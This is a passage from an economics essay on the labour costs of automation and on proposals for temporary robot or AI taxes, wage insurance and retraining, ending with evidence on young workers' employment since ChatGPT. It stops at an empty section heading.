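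The tax change plausibly reduced robot purchases, since *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that Japanese firms bought more robots when they qualified for a tax credit. A 30% fall is harder to accept, because the change raised the cost of a robot by about 2%, so each 1% increase in price would have had to reduce purchases by about 14%. Companies have sometimes reacted strongly to small tax changes, and Braun cites a study in which investment fell by 17–20% when firms lost a tax advantage of roughly similar value. But there are several reasons to suspect that the tax change was not the only cause.

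Robot installations in South Korea had already begun to fall in 2017, even though companies that expected a smaller tax credit had a reason to buy early. The gap with Japan persisted through 2021, although the Korean government had raised the credit in 2020 and then replaced it. Japan is also an imperfect comparison because it changed its own tax credit during the period.

The results for individual firms raise a similar doubt. Affected firms cut their annual investment by almost 3% of total assets, compared with a typical rate of about 6%. That is a very large response to losing two cents per dollar spent on automation, especially as only about a quarter of large firms used the credit. The government's other measures against large companies may also have discouraged investment.

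### Did it protect jobs?

The evidence on jobs is much weaker. Holtmann and colleagues reported in their 2025 abstract that affected firms increased employment. In the 2026 version, the average increase is 2%, with a margin of error of more than 3 percentage points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero. Older and larger firms, which can usually raise money more easily, employed about 4% more people than comparable unaffected firms. Their wage bills did not rise measurably, and Braun infers that they mostly hired low-paid workers.

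In Braun's interpretation, these firms hired people instead of buying robots. But the data do not record individual firms' robot purchases, and total investment at these firms did not fall. The younger and smaller firms did cut investment, but showed no clear gain in jobs. The difference between the two groups' employment results is also well within the margin of error.

A 2024 working paper by Kang, Lee and Quach, which Braun summarises, supports the idea of some substitution. At affected firms with revenues between 50 and 200 billion won (roughly $40–150 million), employment was 3.8% higher and earnings per worker were lower.

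Even if both estimates are right, they apply to the affected firms, not to the country as a whole. Those firms may have hired people who would otherwise have worked for smaller companies. The minimum wage also rose by 16% in 2018, which probably hurt small employers most. If that led small employers to hire less, larger firms would look better by comparison even if the tax change hadn't helped them.

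There is reasonable evidence that the smaller credit reduced robot purchases, but none that it raised total employment in South Korea. The results reported in the two studies don't show whether the extra workers were new recruits or incumbents who would otherwise have lost their jobs, so it is impossible to say how much the measure benefited any worker or to calculate a cost per job like the one for New Jersey's attendants.

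The Korean case doesn't support opponents of slowing automation either. ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026), a think-tank article prompted by a dispute between the carmaker and its union, argues that slower adoption does not save domestic jobs in the long run because investment can move abroad. An opinion column in The Korea Times (2025) argues similarly against taxing robots and calls for a larger investment credit. But South Korea had about 1,012 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, more than almost any other country, and a two-point change that lasted two years was too small and too brief to test what would happen if the country fell behind.

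## What gradual and sudden job loss cost workers

In the hypothetical occupation of 100,000 workers, a slow decline spared 39,000 people a dismissal. The value of that depends on how much a dismissal costs a worker and how much people lose when their occupation shrinks slowly without their being dismissed, since a gradual decline can also hold back pay. Economists have estimated both losses by tracking individual workers' earnings in government records, in one case for 28 years.

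### Mass layoffs

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, followed people in Pennsylvania who left their employers between 1980 and 1986. All had been with the same firm for at least six years, and most were in their thirties or forties. To exclude people who had quit or performed badly, they concentrated on firms that cut their workforce by more than 30%. They compared the earnings of people who left these firms with those of similar workers who kept their jobs.

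Six years after the layoff, the displaced workers still earned about 25% less than expected, and their earnings had hardly recovered since the third year. Their pay began to fall behind about three years before they left, as temporary layoffs became more common. Using only their pay in the last year before they left as the baseline would have missed nearly half of the loss.

Switching to a different kind of work explains only part of the loss. Manufacturing workers who moved to another sector earned 38% less than expected, but even those who found a job in the same narrow industry earned 20% less. Jacobson and colleagues concluded that much of the loss came from losing something valuable that was specific to the old employer, though they couldn't identify what it was. This complicates the case for delay, because a worker laid off at the end of a 12-year ban would lose the same thing, and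 may have built up more of it by then.

Pennsylvania was an especially bad place to lose a job in the early 1980s. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (Couch and Placzek, 2010) found that displaced workers in Connecticut earned over 30% less at first and up to 15% less after six years.

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) gives national figures based on Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. The men in the study were 50 or younger, had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees, and lost their jobs when the firm made large and lasting job cuts. Over 20 years, with losses discounted by 5% a year, they lost an average of 1.7 years of their previous pay, or about 12% of what they would otherwise have earned. For women, the average loss was 1.5 years of pay.

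The loss was much larger when jobs were scarce:

| National unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Loss in years of previous pay | Loss as a share of expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.1 | 10% |
| 5–5.9% | 1.6 | 11% |
| 6–6.9% | 1.6 | 11% |
| 7–7.9% | 2.1 | 14% |
| 8% or more | 2.8 | 20% |

Mass layoffs are also more common in recessions. The share of such men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs rose from 1.9% in 1980 to 5.0% in 1983.

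The estimates change little when economists compare everyone at firms that made mass layoffs, including the workers those firms kept, with everyone at firms that did not. They make this comparison because employers might lay off their weaker workers, in which case some of the loss would have happened anyway.

Studies link job loss to higher death rates as well as lower earnings. Davis and von Wachter describe a study of men in Pennsylvania who lost stable jobs in the early 1980s. The men's death rates rose by as much as 100% in the first years after they lost their jobs. If the higher rates persisted, they would shorten the men's lives by 1 to 1.5 years. Davis and von Wachter regard this as a very bad case, but studies in Sweden and Norway also found that deaths rose after job loss.

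These estimates can be used to calculate the pay lost through dismissals in the hypothetical occupation. Models of taxing or slowing automation rely on similar estimates. Men displaced when unemployment was below 6% lost an average of 1.4 years' pay. At that loss per dismissal, slowing the decline from three years to 15 is worthwhile if the machine saves less than about 15% of a year's pay per post. If the loss is 2.8 years' pay, the threshold is about 30%. Both thresholds rest on the assumption that workers who avoid dismissal lose nothing from a slow decline.

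### Occupations that shrink slowly

*Individual consequences of occupational decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption in Sweden. It followed about 877,000 people from 1985, when they were working and aged 25 to 36, until 2013. It classed an occupation as declining if employment in the matching American occupation fell by at least 25% between the mid-1980s and 2016. In 1985, about 13% of Swedish employees worked in declining occupations, including typists, machine fitters and seamstresses.

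Workers who started in declining occupations earned about 5% less over the 28 years than people of the same age, sex, education, region and initial pay. The difference fell to about 2% when the economists also compared similar occupations and industries. Those who started in declining occupations also spent two to six fewer months employed, out of an average of about 23 years. Losses were similar where technology had probably caused the decline.

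Edin and colleagues treat 2–5% as an upper limit on the average loss, because workers in other occupations probably gained from the same technologies. Many workers left declining occupations in time, and those who started in one were about half as likely as other workers to still be in their original occupation in 2013.

Losses were much larger than average among the lowest-paid third of workers within each occupation, who lost 8–11% of their earnings and more than a year of employment. A simple economic model predicts instead that the best typists lose most, because they give up high pay for typing and may be only average cashiers. The model fits the results better if weaker workers also take longer to find any new job. Even a slow decline cost the lowest-paid third about as large a share of earnings as a mass layoff cost the average American man when unemployment was low.

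The losses were also less gradual than the decline in jobs. Workers in declining occupations fell furthest behind during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s. An occupation that shrinks over 30 years may still shed many of its workers during two recessions.

### Does slower decline reduce the loss?

The gap between losses from gradual decline and losses from layoffs is narrower within each country than the gap between the Swedish 2–5% and the American 12%. Layoffs also cost workers less in Sweden, where Edin and colleagues put the loss after a mass layoff at 4–6% of annual earnings, compared with 7–14% in the United States. The working paper *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States* found that gradual decline led to a loss of about 5% for American workers.

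Even within a country, the figures are not directly comparable, because those for layoffs cover only people who lost their jobs, while those for declining occupations average over everyone who started in them, including workers who were never at risk. In the hypothetical three-year decline, employers dismiss 48% of the original workers. The table shows the average loss across all the original workers if those dismissed lost as much as people do in a mass layoff and the other 52% lost nothing.

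| | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per worker in a mass layoff | 4–6% | 7–14% |
| Average over an occupation that dismisses 48% | 2–3% | 3–7% |
| Average over occupations that declined gradually | 2–5% | about 5% |

On these figures, a fast decline costs the average worker no more than a slow one. The calculation is crude and probably understates the cost of the fast decline, because tens of thousands of people with the same skills would be looking for work at once, and pay would probably fall for those who kept their jobs. On the other hand, the Swedish occupations shrank less than the hypothetical one. By the study's rough measure, their employment ended up a fifth to a third lower than in comparable occupations, and a fast decline of that size would have required fewer dismissals than the hypothetical one.

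The two kinds of study also differ in more than the speed of job loss. The layoff studies selected workers with years of service at firms in trouble, who had more to lose than a typical 30-year-old Swede in 1985. A mass layoff can also depress a whole town's economy, so displaced workers look for jobs while other local employers are losing customers. Edin and colleagues think gradual decline costs workers less because retirement and reduced hiring account for part of it, and people can move to another job without a spell of unemployment. That is plausible, but their study did not compare fast and slow declines.

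Davis and von Wachter provide more direct evidence that timing matters, because they compared men who met the same conditions but lost their jobs in different years. The loss was more than two and a half times as large when unemployment was above 8% as when it was below 5%. A sudden collapse of one occupation could have a similar but probably milder effect on its workers, since employers in other fields would still be hiring, as they were for most of the young women who could no longer become telephone operators.

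A restriction can therefore help by replacing dismissals with attrition and voluntary moves, or by keeping dismissals out of a recession. A ban with a fixed end date does neither reliably, since nobody knows years ahead what the labour market will be like when it ends. A limit on dismissals that tightened when unemployment rose would target the dismissals that cost workers most, but it would also burden employers when they could least afford it.

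### The China trade shock

Imports from China grew rapidly in the 2000s, especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. While imports were surging, areas that made competing goods lost factory jobs and did not gain enough other jobs to replace them. American economists had expected workers to move to other industries and regions, which would have spread the damage thinly.

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used census records to follow both areas and individual workers until 2019. Like the robot studies, it compared more and less exposed commuting zones, so its results leave out gains that the whole country shared, such as cheaper goods.

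Employment in exposed areas began to catch up after about 2010. By 2019, areas with one standard deviation more exposure, a fairly typical difference between areas, had gained extra jobs equal to about 2% of their original working-age population. More than half of these jobs were in the lowest-paid third, many of them in shops, restaurants, schools and health care.

Most of the workers who had been there in 2000 did not get these jobs. According to the abstract of the working paper by Autor and colleagues, the recovery came almost entirely from young adults and from immigrants taking their first American jobs. Former factory workers did not fully recover their earnings. Most stayed in the labour force and in the same towns, growing older as the work there changed.

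Among people who worked in manufacturing in 2000, one standard deviation more exposure had the following effects by 2019:

| Where they worked | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing, same area | −1.2 |
| Any job in another area | −1.6 |
| Other industries, same area | +2.5 |

The drop in moves to other areas was surprising, since economists had expected people to leave. The share of these workers with any job was almost one percentage point lower in 2010, but most of that gap had closed by 2019. The quality of their jobs recovered less well. Workers from the lower and middle thirds of the earnings range became less likely to reach well-paid jobs, while the best-paid third had almost caught up with similar workers elsewhere. As in Sweden, the lowest-paid workers lost the most.

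Some of this harm was specific to trade. Imports closed whole factories, so a plant's welders, clerks and managers could all lose their jobs together. A firm that automates often stays in business and can move some people to other work, as German manufacturers did. So equally fast automation might do less damage to a region.

Many incumbent workers in the exposed areas were left permanently worse off, even though local employment alone might have made it look as if those areas had adjusted by 2019. Protection that arrives after the losses may do little to help these workers. Autor and colleagues cite research suggesting that import tariffs did little to reduce joblessness in hard-hit regions.

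### Retraining and wage insurance

Extra time helps workers only if they can use it to get a better job. The Pennsylvania workers had some warning because their pay began to slip three years before the layoff, but they still lost a quarter of their earnings. Retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a worse-paid job, are meant to reduce the losses from changing jobs.

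The main American evidence on wage insurance comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Its standard version offered longer unemployment benefits and required participants to train. Workers aged 50 or older could instead choose wage insurance, which did not require training, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. NBER, an American economic research organisation, says the insurance paid up to half of the gap between a worker's old wage and new one, for up to two years.

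*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just old enough to qualify for wage insurance with others slightly too young. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the long run, mostly because they spent less time without a job. Their higher long-run earnings suggest that the subsidy did not usually push people into unsuitable jobs that left them badly paid when it ended, which had been one worry. The paper also found that the programme paid for itself, even on conservative assumptions.

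But the payments are small compared with the losses. Someone who earned $50,000 and took a job at $40,000 would receive at most $10,000 over two years, or a fifth of a year's old pay. The average man in a mass layoff lost more than eight times as much relative to his old pay. The results come from people close to 50 and may not apply to workers in their twenties. Wage insurance still has an advantage over any delay, because employers can use the new technology immediately and the government pays only people who have lost a job and found another.

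*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that the retraining and wage-insurance versions of the trade programme might have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings in Virginia. In Sweden, which spends heavily on retraining, the lowest-paid workers in declining occupations spent more time on courses and still lost 8–11% of their earnings. They might have lost more without the courses, but the training clearly did not make up for the decline.

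Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, examined 1.9 million periods of training that the US government funded between 2012 and 2024. They compared trainees with similar jobseekers who had received only help with their job search. For people from occupations with high AI exposure, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024.

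Most of the improvement came from people moving into work less exposed to AI. An early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), reported that trainees who aimed for AI-intensive occupations had 29% smaller pay gains than exposed workers who took more general training. It also estimated that workers in 25–40% of occupations could raise their pay by moving to more AI-intensive work.

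These gains may not last. The same abstract attributed them to the most recent years, when employers were short of staff and perhaps more willing to hire people with a new certificate. A large wave of AI layoffs would leave many more trainees competing for fewer openings. An occupation that looked safe in 2024 may also be exposed by the time someone has trained for it, because AI systems can now do much longer and more varied tasks.

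The trainees also weren't typical of everyone whose work AI can do. Their most common AI-exposed occupations were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, according to a Harvard Gazette interview (2025). A lawyer or programmer who retrains may have to give up much higher pay.

Better-paid workers may need less help, though. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores occupations on an index of characteristics that should help their workers change jobs. Of the 34.7 million Americans in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 23.9 million are in occupations that score above the median. The other nearly 11 million are less well placed to move. The index predicts how workers would cope with a layoff but doesn't measure how they fared after one. If the index is right, a restriction covering every exposed occupation would mostly protect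 people with relatively good prospects of finding other work.

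## The proposal to tax automation temporarily

Retraining and wage insurance help workers only after a machine has replaced them. Some economists also propose slowing automation with a tax of a few percent that falls to zero once the affected workers have changed occupation or retired. The old jobs would still disappear, but gradually, as in the hypothetical occupation's 15-year decline rather than under the 12-year ban.

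### Why a tax on machines usually wastes output

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax the goods that firms use to make other goods, even if it wants to redistribute income. Robots are such goods. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and would replace labour costing $103,000. A 5% tax raises the robot's price to $105,000, so the firm keeps using labour. Society spends $103,000 on work that a $100,000 robot could have done, and the government collects no tax. The government would do better to let the firm buy the robot and use part of the saving to help the workers.

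That advice assumes that the government can tax each kind of worker separately. To compensate welders who lose out to robots, it may need to tax a welder less than a manager who earns the same amount. But real income taxes depend on earnings, not occupation. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, drop the assumption and find that a robot tax can be useful because holding back robots raises welders' pay relative to managers' pay before income tax.

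The income tax alone can redistribute only so much, because a manager could earn a welder's income in far fewer hours. The more generously the government treats that income, the more tempted the manager is to work less. When a robot tax narrows the pay gap, the manager would gain less leisure by cutting back to the welder's income, so the government can be more generous to welders.

### Incumbents who can no longer switch

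In a model by Rebelo and colleagues, people choose a routine or non-routine occupation before they start work and keep it for a 40-year career. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. A robot tax supports the pay of routine workers who chose their occupation before robots became cheap, but it also makes routine work more attractive to new entrants even as that work shrinks. The best tax therefore falls as the older routine workers retire.

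The 2020 revision of the paper, whose model is fitted to American data for 1987–2017, puts the best tax on robots at 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the third and zero after that. An earlier summary on VoxEU gave 7%, 3% and 1%. After a 2017 tax reform, the American tax system already imposed the equivalent of about 1.8% on robots, so the initial increase would be only about three percentage points.

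The overall gain is equivalent to a 0.21% rise in consumption, compared with an equally well-designed income tax without a robot tax. But some older routine workers gain as much as 2.2%, while workers already in non-routine jobs lose roughly as much.

The tax should end sooner if technical progress is faster. If robots became cheaper as quickly as computers did between 1995 and 2015, the best rate would be 5.7% in the first decade and 0.2% in the second. Workers in routine jobs would need help sooner, but discouraging the use of such cheap robots would soon reduce output too much.

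The plan also depends on later governments letting the tax expire. Every decade there is a new group of workers who can no longer switch occupations, and a government that cares about them will be tempted to renew the tax. Young people who expect this have less reason to avoid routine work. Rebelo and colleagues calculated that if the government treated routine workers as generously as it would if occupational choices were fixed, but young people could in fact respond, the share choosing non-routine work would fall by almost 40 percentage points. Employers on the East Coast docks have been paying container royalties since 1960, which suggests that the risk of repeated renewal is realistic.

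### A tax set by its effect on wages

Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, also assume that the income tax can't distinguish between occupations, but they avoid modelling how robots replace people. They derive the best tax from the effect of robots on wages at different points in the income distribution. Put very simply:

best tax per robot ≈ value of the reduction in wage inequality from having one robot fewer

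A $2,000 tax on each robot keeps out robots that would have saved up to $2,000 more than they cost. The argument is that raising the tax is worthwhile until the saving lost by keeping out one more robot equals the benefit from lower inequality.

People disagree about how much lower inequality is worth. One of the formulas doesn't depend on the answer, because it combines the robot tax with a change in the income tax that keeps people at every income level as well off as before. If the government then has money left over, the robot tax was worth introducing.

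Applied to American evidence, this method gives a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?*, an MIT news article (Dizikes, 2022). An April 2022 draft by Costinot and Werning had given 3.78% to 6.42%. South Korea's reduction of a tax credit raised the cost of a robot by about 2%, which is within the final range. The tax is small partly because income taxes can already do most of the redistribution, so a robot tax is useful only for the part that is expensive to achieve through income taxes.

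Costinot and Werning's tax has no end date, but it may shrink as robots spread, because each additional robot then changes wages less. The best tax on robots could therefore fall even while inequality rises. Their 2018 abstract adds that technological progress is still welcome even when a government has only limited ways to redistribute. Their work therefore supports taxing the adoption of machines but not restricting their development.

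Their case for a tax, like that of Rebelo and colleagues, starts from evidence that automation widens the gap between low and high earners. AI may instead narrow that gap by replacing well-paid office work. In Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, the best policy is at first to subsidise AI, because AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual workers. A tax becomes optimal only when manual jobs start to attract cognitive workers. Adding a basic income doesn't change either result. Because workers in the model cannot change type, it has no period of adjustment and can't show whether AI is arriving too quickly.

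### Workers who cannot borrow

In the other models, the reason for a tax is its effect on inequality. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that employers automate too fast even if the government puts no value on equality. They drop the assumption that displaced workers can borrow against their future earnings.

In the model, automation lowers pay in one group of occupations, and workers gradually leave for other occupations. They have to wait for an opportunity to move, spend three to four months unemployed on average, and lose 18% of their productivity because some of their skills are useless in the new job. Their income therefore drops and later partly recovers. They would like to borrow while their income is low and repay later, but banks rarely lend against future income from a job the borrower hasn't found yet.

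A displaced clerk might spend $30,000 a year while she looks for a new occupation and expect to spend $45,000 a year five years later. In the published model, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person already spends:

value of $1 now ÷ value of $1 in five years = 45,000 ÷ 30,000 = 1.5

The clerk would give up $1.50 of her income in five years for $1 now, even before counting ordinary impatience. An investor who can save at 2% interest would give up only about $1.10. If automation costs the clerk $1 in wages now and brings her $1.30 in five years, it makes her worse off, even though it looks like a good investment at the market interest rate.

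Firms use the market interest rate to weigh the early cost of automation against the extra output, much of which arrives later, as displaced workers become productive elsewhere. Displaced workers are "effectively more impatient than firms", as Beraja and Zorzi (2023) put it in an earlier version of their paper. A firm deciding how much to automate ignores that it is lowering these workers' pay when they most need the money.

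This is an unusual externality. When a firm's decision lowers someone's wage, economists normally treat the loss as a transfer, because an employer or customer gains the same amount. Here the gain doesn't offset the loss, because the worker loses income when it is worth more to her than the market interest rate implies.

The argument needs slow movement between jobs as well as limits on borrowing. If the clerk could move immediately, she might be permanently poorer, but she would have no temporary dip to borrow for. If she could borrow freely, she would value present and future income at the same interest rate as the firm. In either case a government might still want to help her because she is poorer, but automation would not be too fast on grounds of efficiency. (A shortage of retraining places, which Levy Yeyati (2026) models in *Too Fast to Adjust*, is a separate reason to go slowly.)

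Beraja and Zorzi prove that a government could make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off, but only if it both taxes automation and discourages some displaced workers from moving into other occupations, where they would push down pay. If the government only taxes automation, some people end up worse off.

### How much slower, and for how long

To estimate the size of the tax, Beraja and Zorzi fitted a more detailed model to the American economy from 1980, when 56% of workers were in routine occupations. The model includes unemployment benefits, income taxes and realistic differences in savings. Without a tax, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level, and with the best tax it takes 22. If automation followed a simple curve with those halfway points, it would reach about 27% of its final level after ten years with the tax, compared with 35% without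 it.

The tax starts at about 5% of the cost of the investment, rises to 6.5–7% over a decade and falls to nearly zero by year 25. By then most displaced workers have moved or retired, and young people have chosen other occupations. The tax is no longer justified because nobody still needs to borrow to get through the change.

Under the tax, workers who start in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of a permanent 0.80% rise in consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%, or about $100 a year for a household that spends $50,000. The tax leaves the final extent of automation about the same but spreads the losses from it more evenly.

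Earlier claims about the benefits were far larger. In *Study*, a 2022 Dartmouth news release, Beraja said that halving the pace of automation would be worth as much as a permanent 4% increase in consumption. The release also suggested that the tax could end after about 40 years. The table compares the working paper by Beraja and Zorzi (2022) with the later versions.

| Version | Years to halfway, no tax | Years to halfway, best tax | Overall gain |
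|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 47 | 3.8% |
| 2023 | 15 | 22 | 0.20% |
| 2024 | 16 | 22 | 0.20% |

The mechanism still operates after these revisions, but the gain is about 95% smaller. Several assumptions changed at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. In the 2022 version, relative pay in automated occupations fell by about 35% in 15 years. The published version matches wage data that show a fall closer to 20% over the same period. The 2022 version also assumed that people were much more impatient and more averse to swings in their spending. Even in that version, assuming that people had plenty of savings cut the gain from 3.8% to 0.6%.

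The published estimate changes much less, staying between 0.19% and 0.29% when Beraja and Zorzi vary savings, job mobility and how quickly the technology wears out. It could still be too low, because workers in the model are never dismissed. They choose to leave when their pay falls, so the model omits much of the damage that Jacobson and colleagues found after mass layoffs. Beraja and Zorzi also report larger gains when wages diverge faster than they did in the past, which is a reason to take the argument more seriously if AI spreads quickly.

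Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, make a broader case for gradual change. More workers can leave a declining occupation before their pay falls far if the shock is gradual rather than sudden. Lehr and Restrepo derive a path for temporary taxes that accounts for existing income taxes and assistance programmes, and for the main side effect of the tax, which is that workers try less hard to leave when it keeps their pay higher. In a 2022 version, they applied the same reasoning to the automation of routine jobs, Chinese imports and Colombia's opening to trade in 1990, which they concluded should have been more gradual.

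### Reasons for a permanent tax

A tax that expires makes sense if automation does harm only during the transition, but some economists think the harm lasts longer. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that automation with "so-so" technologies, which save firms little, leaves employment lower than it should be. They see a case for taxing such automation, but also show that cutting taxes on labour could raise employment. A labour tax cut would make people cheaper to employ without anyone having to decide which machines count as automation.

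The threat to entrants could also last. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) analyzes an economy in which junior jobs train people for senior ones. Automating junior tasks with technology that is barely worth adopting makes these careers less attractive, which eventually leaves the economy with fewer experienced workers and lower output. More productive automation has the opposite effect. If automation that is barely worth adopting does this damage, the damage will continue after today's incumbents retire, so a tax designed around them would end too soon.

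A permanent tax can also be used to share the income from machines, rather than to give workers time to adjust. *Optimal Taxes and Basic Income during an Episode of Automation* considers a government that cares about workers but not business owners. Its best policy is to tax capital more heavily than labour in the long run and pay the difference to workers. Such a tax could finance a basic income for generations.

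### What counts as automation

Software is harder to classify for tax purposes than an industrial robot, which is easy to identify and has a documented purchase price. An accounting firm might use the same AI subscription to help its staff or to replace them. A tax on the subscription would apply to both uses, while a tax on replacement alone would require an official to estimate how many people the firm would have employed without the software. Beraja and Zorzi acknowledge that AI could be difficult to tax for this reason. Their practical examples are narrower and include Nevada's tax on transport companies that use driverless vehicles and a proposal in Geneva to tax shops that install automated checkouts.

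They suggest instead that a firm that automates could owe severance pay or a higher payroll tax if it lays people off. Like a limit on dismissals, this charge would encourage attrition but discourage hiring, and a firm that started without any staff would never pay it.

Governments could also begin by temporarily cutting the subsidies they already give for machines, which would have the same effect on incentives as a tax. Beraja and Zorzi stress that their results don't necessarily support a net tax on automation, because governments may have other good reasons to subsidise investment. A subsidy cut would still be poorly targeted if it applied to all equipment and software, including tools that create work.

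### Lost output and firms that move

A small tax costs little because it stops only the least valuable automation. A 5% tax keeps out machines that would have saved up to 5% more than they cost, or perhaps 2.5% on average. If firms buy a fifth fewer machines as a result, the lost saving is about 0.5% of what they would have spent on machines. Doubling the tax would roughly quadruple the loss, because it would keep out about twice as many machines, and they would have saved about twice as much on average. A ban can cost more because it also blocks machines that would have halved a firm's costs.

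The same arithmetic makes the proposal less useful against very cheap AI. If a firm pays $30,000 for work that software could do for $1,000, a 5% tax adds only $50 to the software's price, too little to delay the switch. A tax large enough to stop the firm from switching would have to be nearly 3,000%, and would sacrifice nearly all the savings. The tax works in Beraja and Zorzi's model because automation there brings only modest gains, with consumption rising by just 5.3% over the first 40 years.

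A tax on automation could also lead firms to produce elsewhere. The models of Beraja and Zorzi and of Rebelo and colleagues leave this out because they describe a single economy. If robots make up 10% of a factory's costs, a 5% tax on them raises its total costs by only half a percent, and few firms would move abroad to avoid that. The risk is greater for office work. Even if a government also taxed AI from foreign suppliers, customers could buy the finished service abroad, and the protected workers would lose the work anyway, as Wiltshire's cloth workers did.

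### Paying workers instead

All these economists agree that the right transfers would be better than a tax on machines. If the government could give displaced workers enough money at the right time, they would not need to borrow, and employers could automate at full speed. The case for the tax depends on transfers being unavailable or too expensive.

Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the government would have to pay $19,116 to each worker who starts in an automated occupation to help them as much as the tax does. The payments would total about $1.1 trillion for the American workforce of 1980. Taxing other workers an average of $4,615 each would still leave a deficit of about $923 billion. By comparison, Trade Adjustment Assistance had a budget of $551 million in 2022, which has a present value of $27.6 billion if paid every year indefinitely.

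The comparison overstates the case against transfers. The $1.1 trillion would go to about 60 million people, and most of it would be money moved from taxpayers, not lost output. The automation tax also lowers other people's wages and dividends, but those losses don't appear in the government's budget. The net loss from the transfers is the harm done by raising the money, which may be considerable, since higher taxes discourage work and could push other households into financial difficulty.

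In their 2022 paper, Beraja and Zorzi also tested a payment of $10,000 to everyone in the automated occupations at the start of the transition. If the government cared only about efficiency, the payment produced a gain of 0.3%, against 3.8% for the tax in that version. If it also valued equality, the gain was 3.0% for the payment, 5.9% for the tax, and 8.7% for the two combined. A single payment at the start is a poor solution to a borrowing problem because many workers will have spent it long before their pay falls.

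Wage insurance has better timing, since it pays people when they take a lower-paid job, and the American programme appears to have covered its own cost. A public loan that workers repaid only after their incomes recovered would target the borrowing problem more directly. Neither the loan nor a temporary tax would make up for a permanent loss of earnings.

Beraja and Zorzi also note that AI language systems tend to affect skilled, higher-income workers, who can borrow more easily than factory workers or cashiers. Their argument for slowing automation is therefore weaker for lawyers than for customer service staff, even if AI can do the same share of both jobs.

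## Entry-level office jobs since ChatGPT

The models behind a temporary tax use decades of data on machines that had already displaced people, while the record for AI begins only in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. So far, that record shows no general loss of jobs in the United States. But employers have cut back on hiring young people for the office work most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

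### What Amodei predicted

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. The interview was published on 28 May 2025, so the forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030. Amodei gave no probability and did not define an entry-level job, so the part about jobs will be hard to check.

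Economists at Anthropic calculated in March 2026 that laying off everyone in the most AI-exposed tenth of the workforce would raise US unemployment from 4% to 13%. By the same arithmetic, unemployment would reach 10% only if about two-thirds of those workers lost their jobs and found no others. The unemployment rate in June 2026 was 4.2%.

Amodei has changed his emphasis since then, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people might spend all their time on the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much. A month later he argued that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology, and called for wage insurance and a basic income. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, is much less worried. He wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect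 AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

### Six facts from payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on young workers in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They also used a second sample going back to 2018 to check what was happening before ChatGPT.

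They ranked occupations by AI exposure in two ways. The main ranking uses 2023 ratings of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A task scores 1 if the model could do so alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. The other ranking uses records of people's requests to Claude, and separates requests to carry out a task (automation) from requests for help with one.

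The August 2026 version of the study reports six facts:

1. There is no sign of widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in these occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
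3. The gap is growing. On the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025.
4. It comes mainly from reduced hiring. Young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this is at least as true in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.
5. The decline is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they mostly use it for help, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.
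6. Employers have adjusted the number of workers more than basic pay. The records leave out bonuses and shares, however, which are a large part of pay in many exposed jobs.

The study's fifth fact is its best evidence that AI is responsible. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10% lower in occupations where automated use of AI was one standard deviation higher. The link was weaker in each older age group. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce that pattern.

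### Where the 19% comes from

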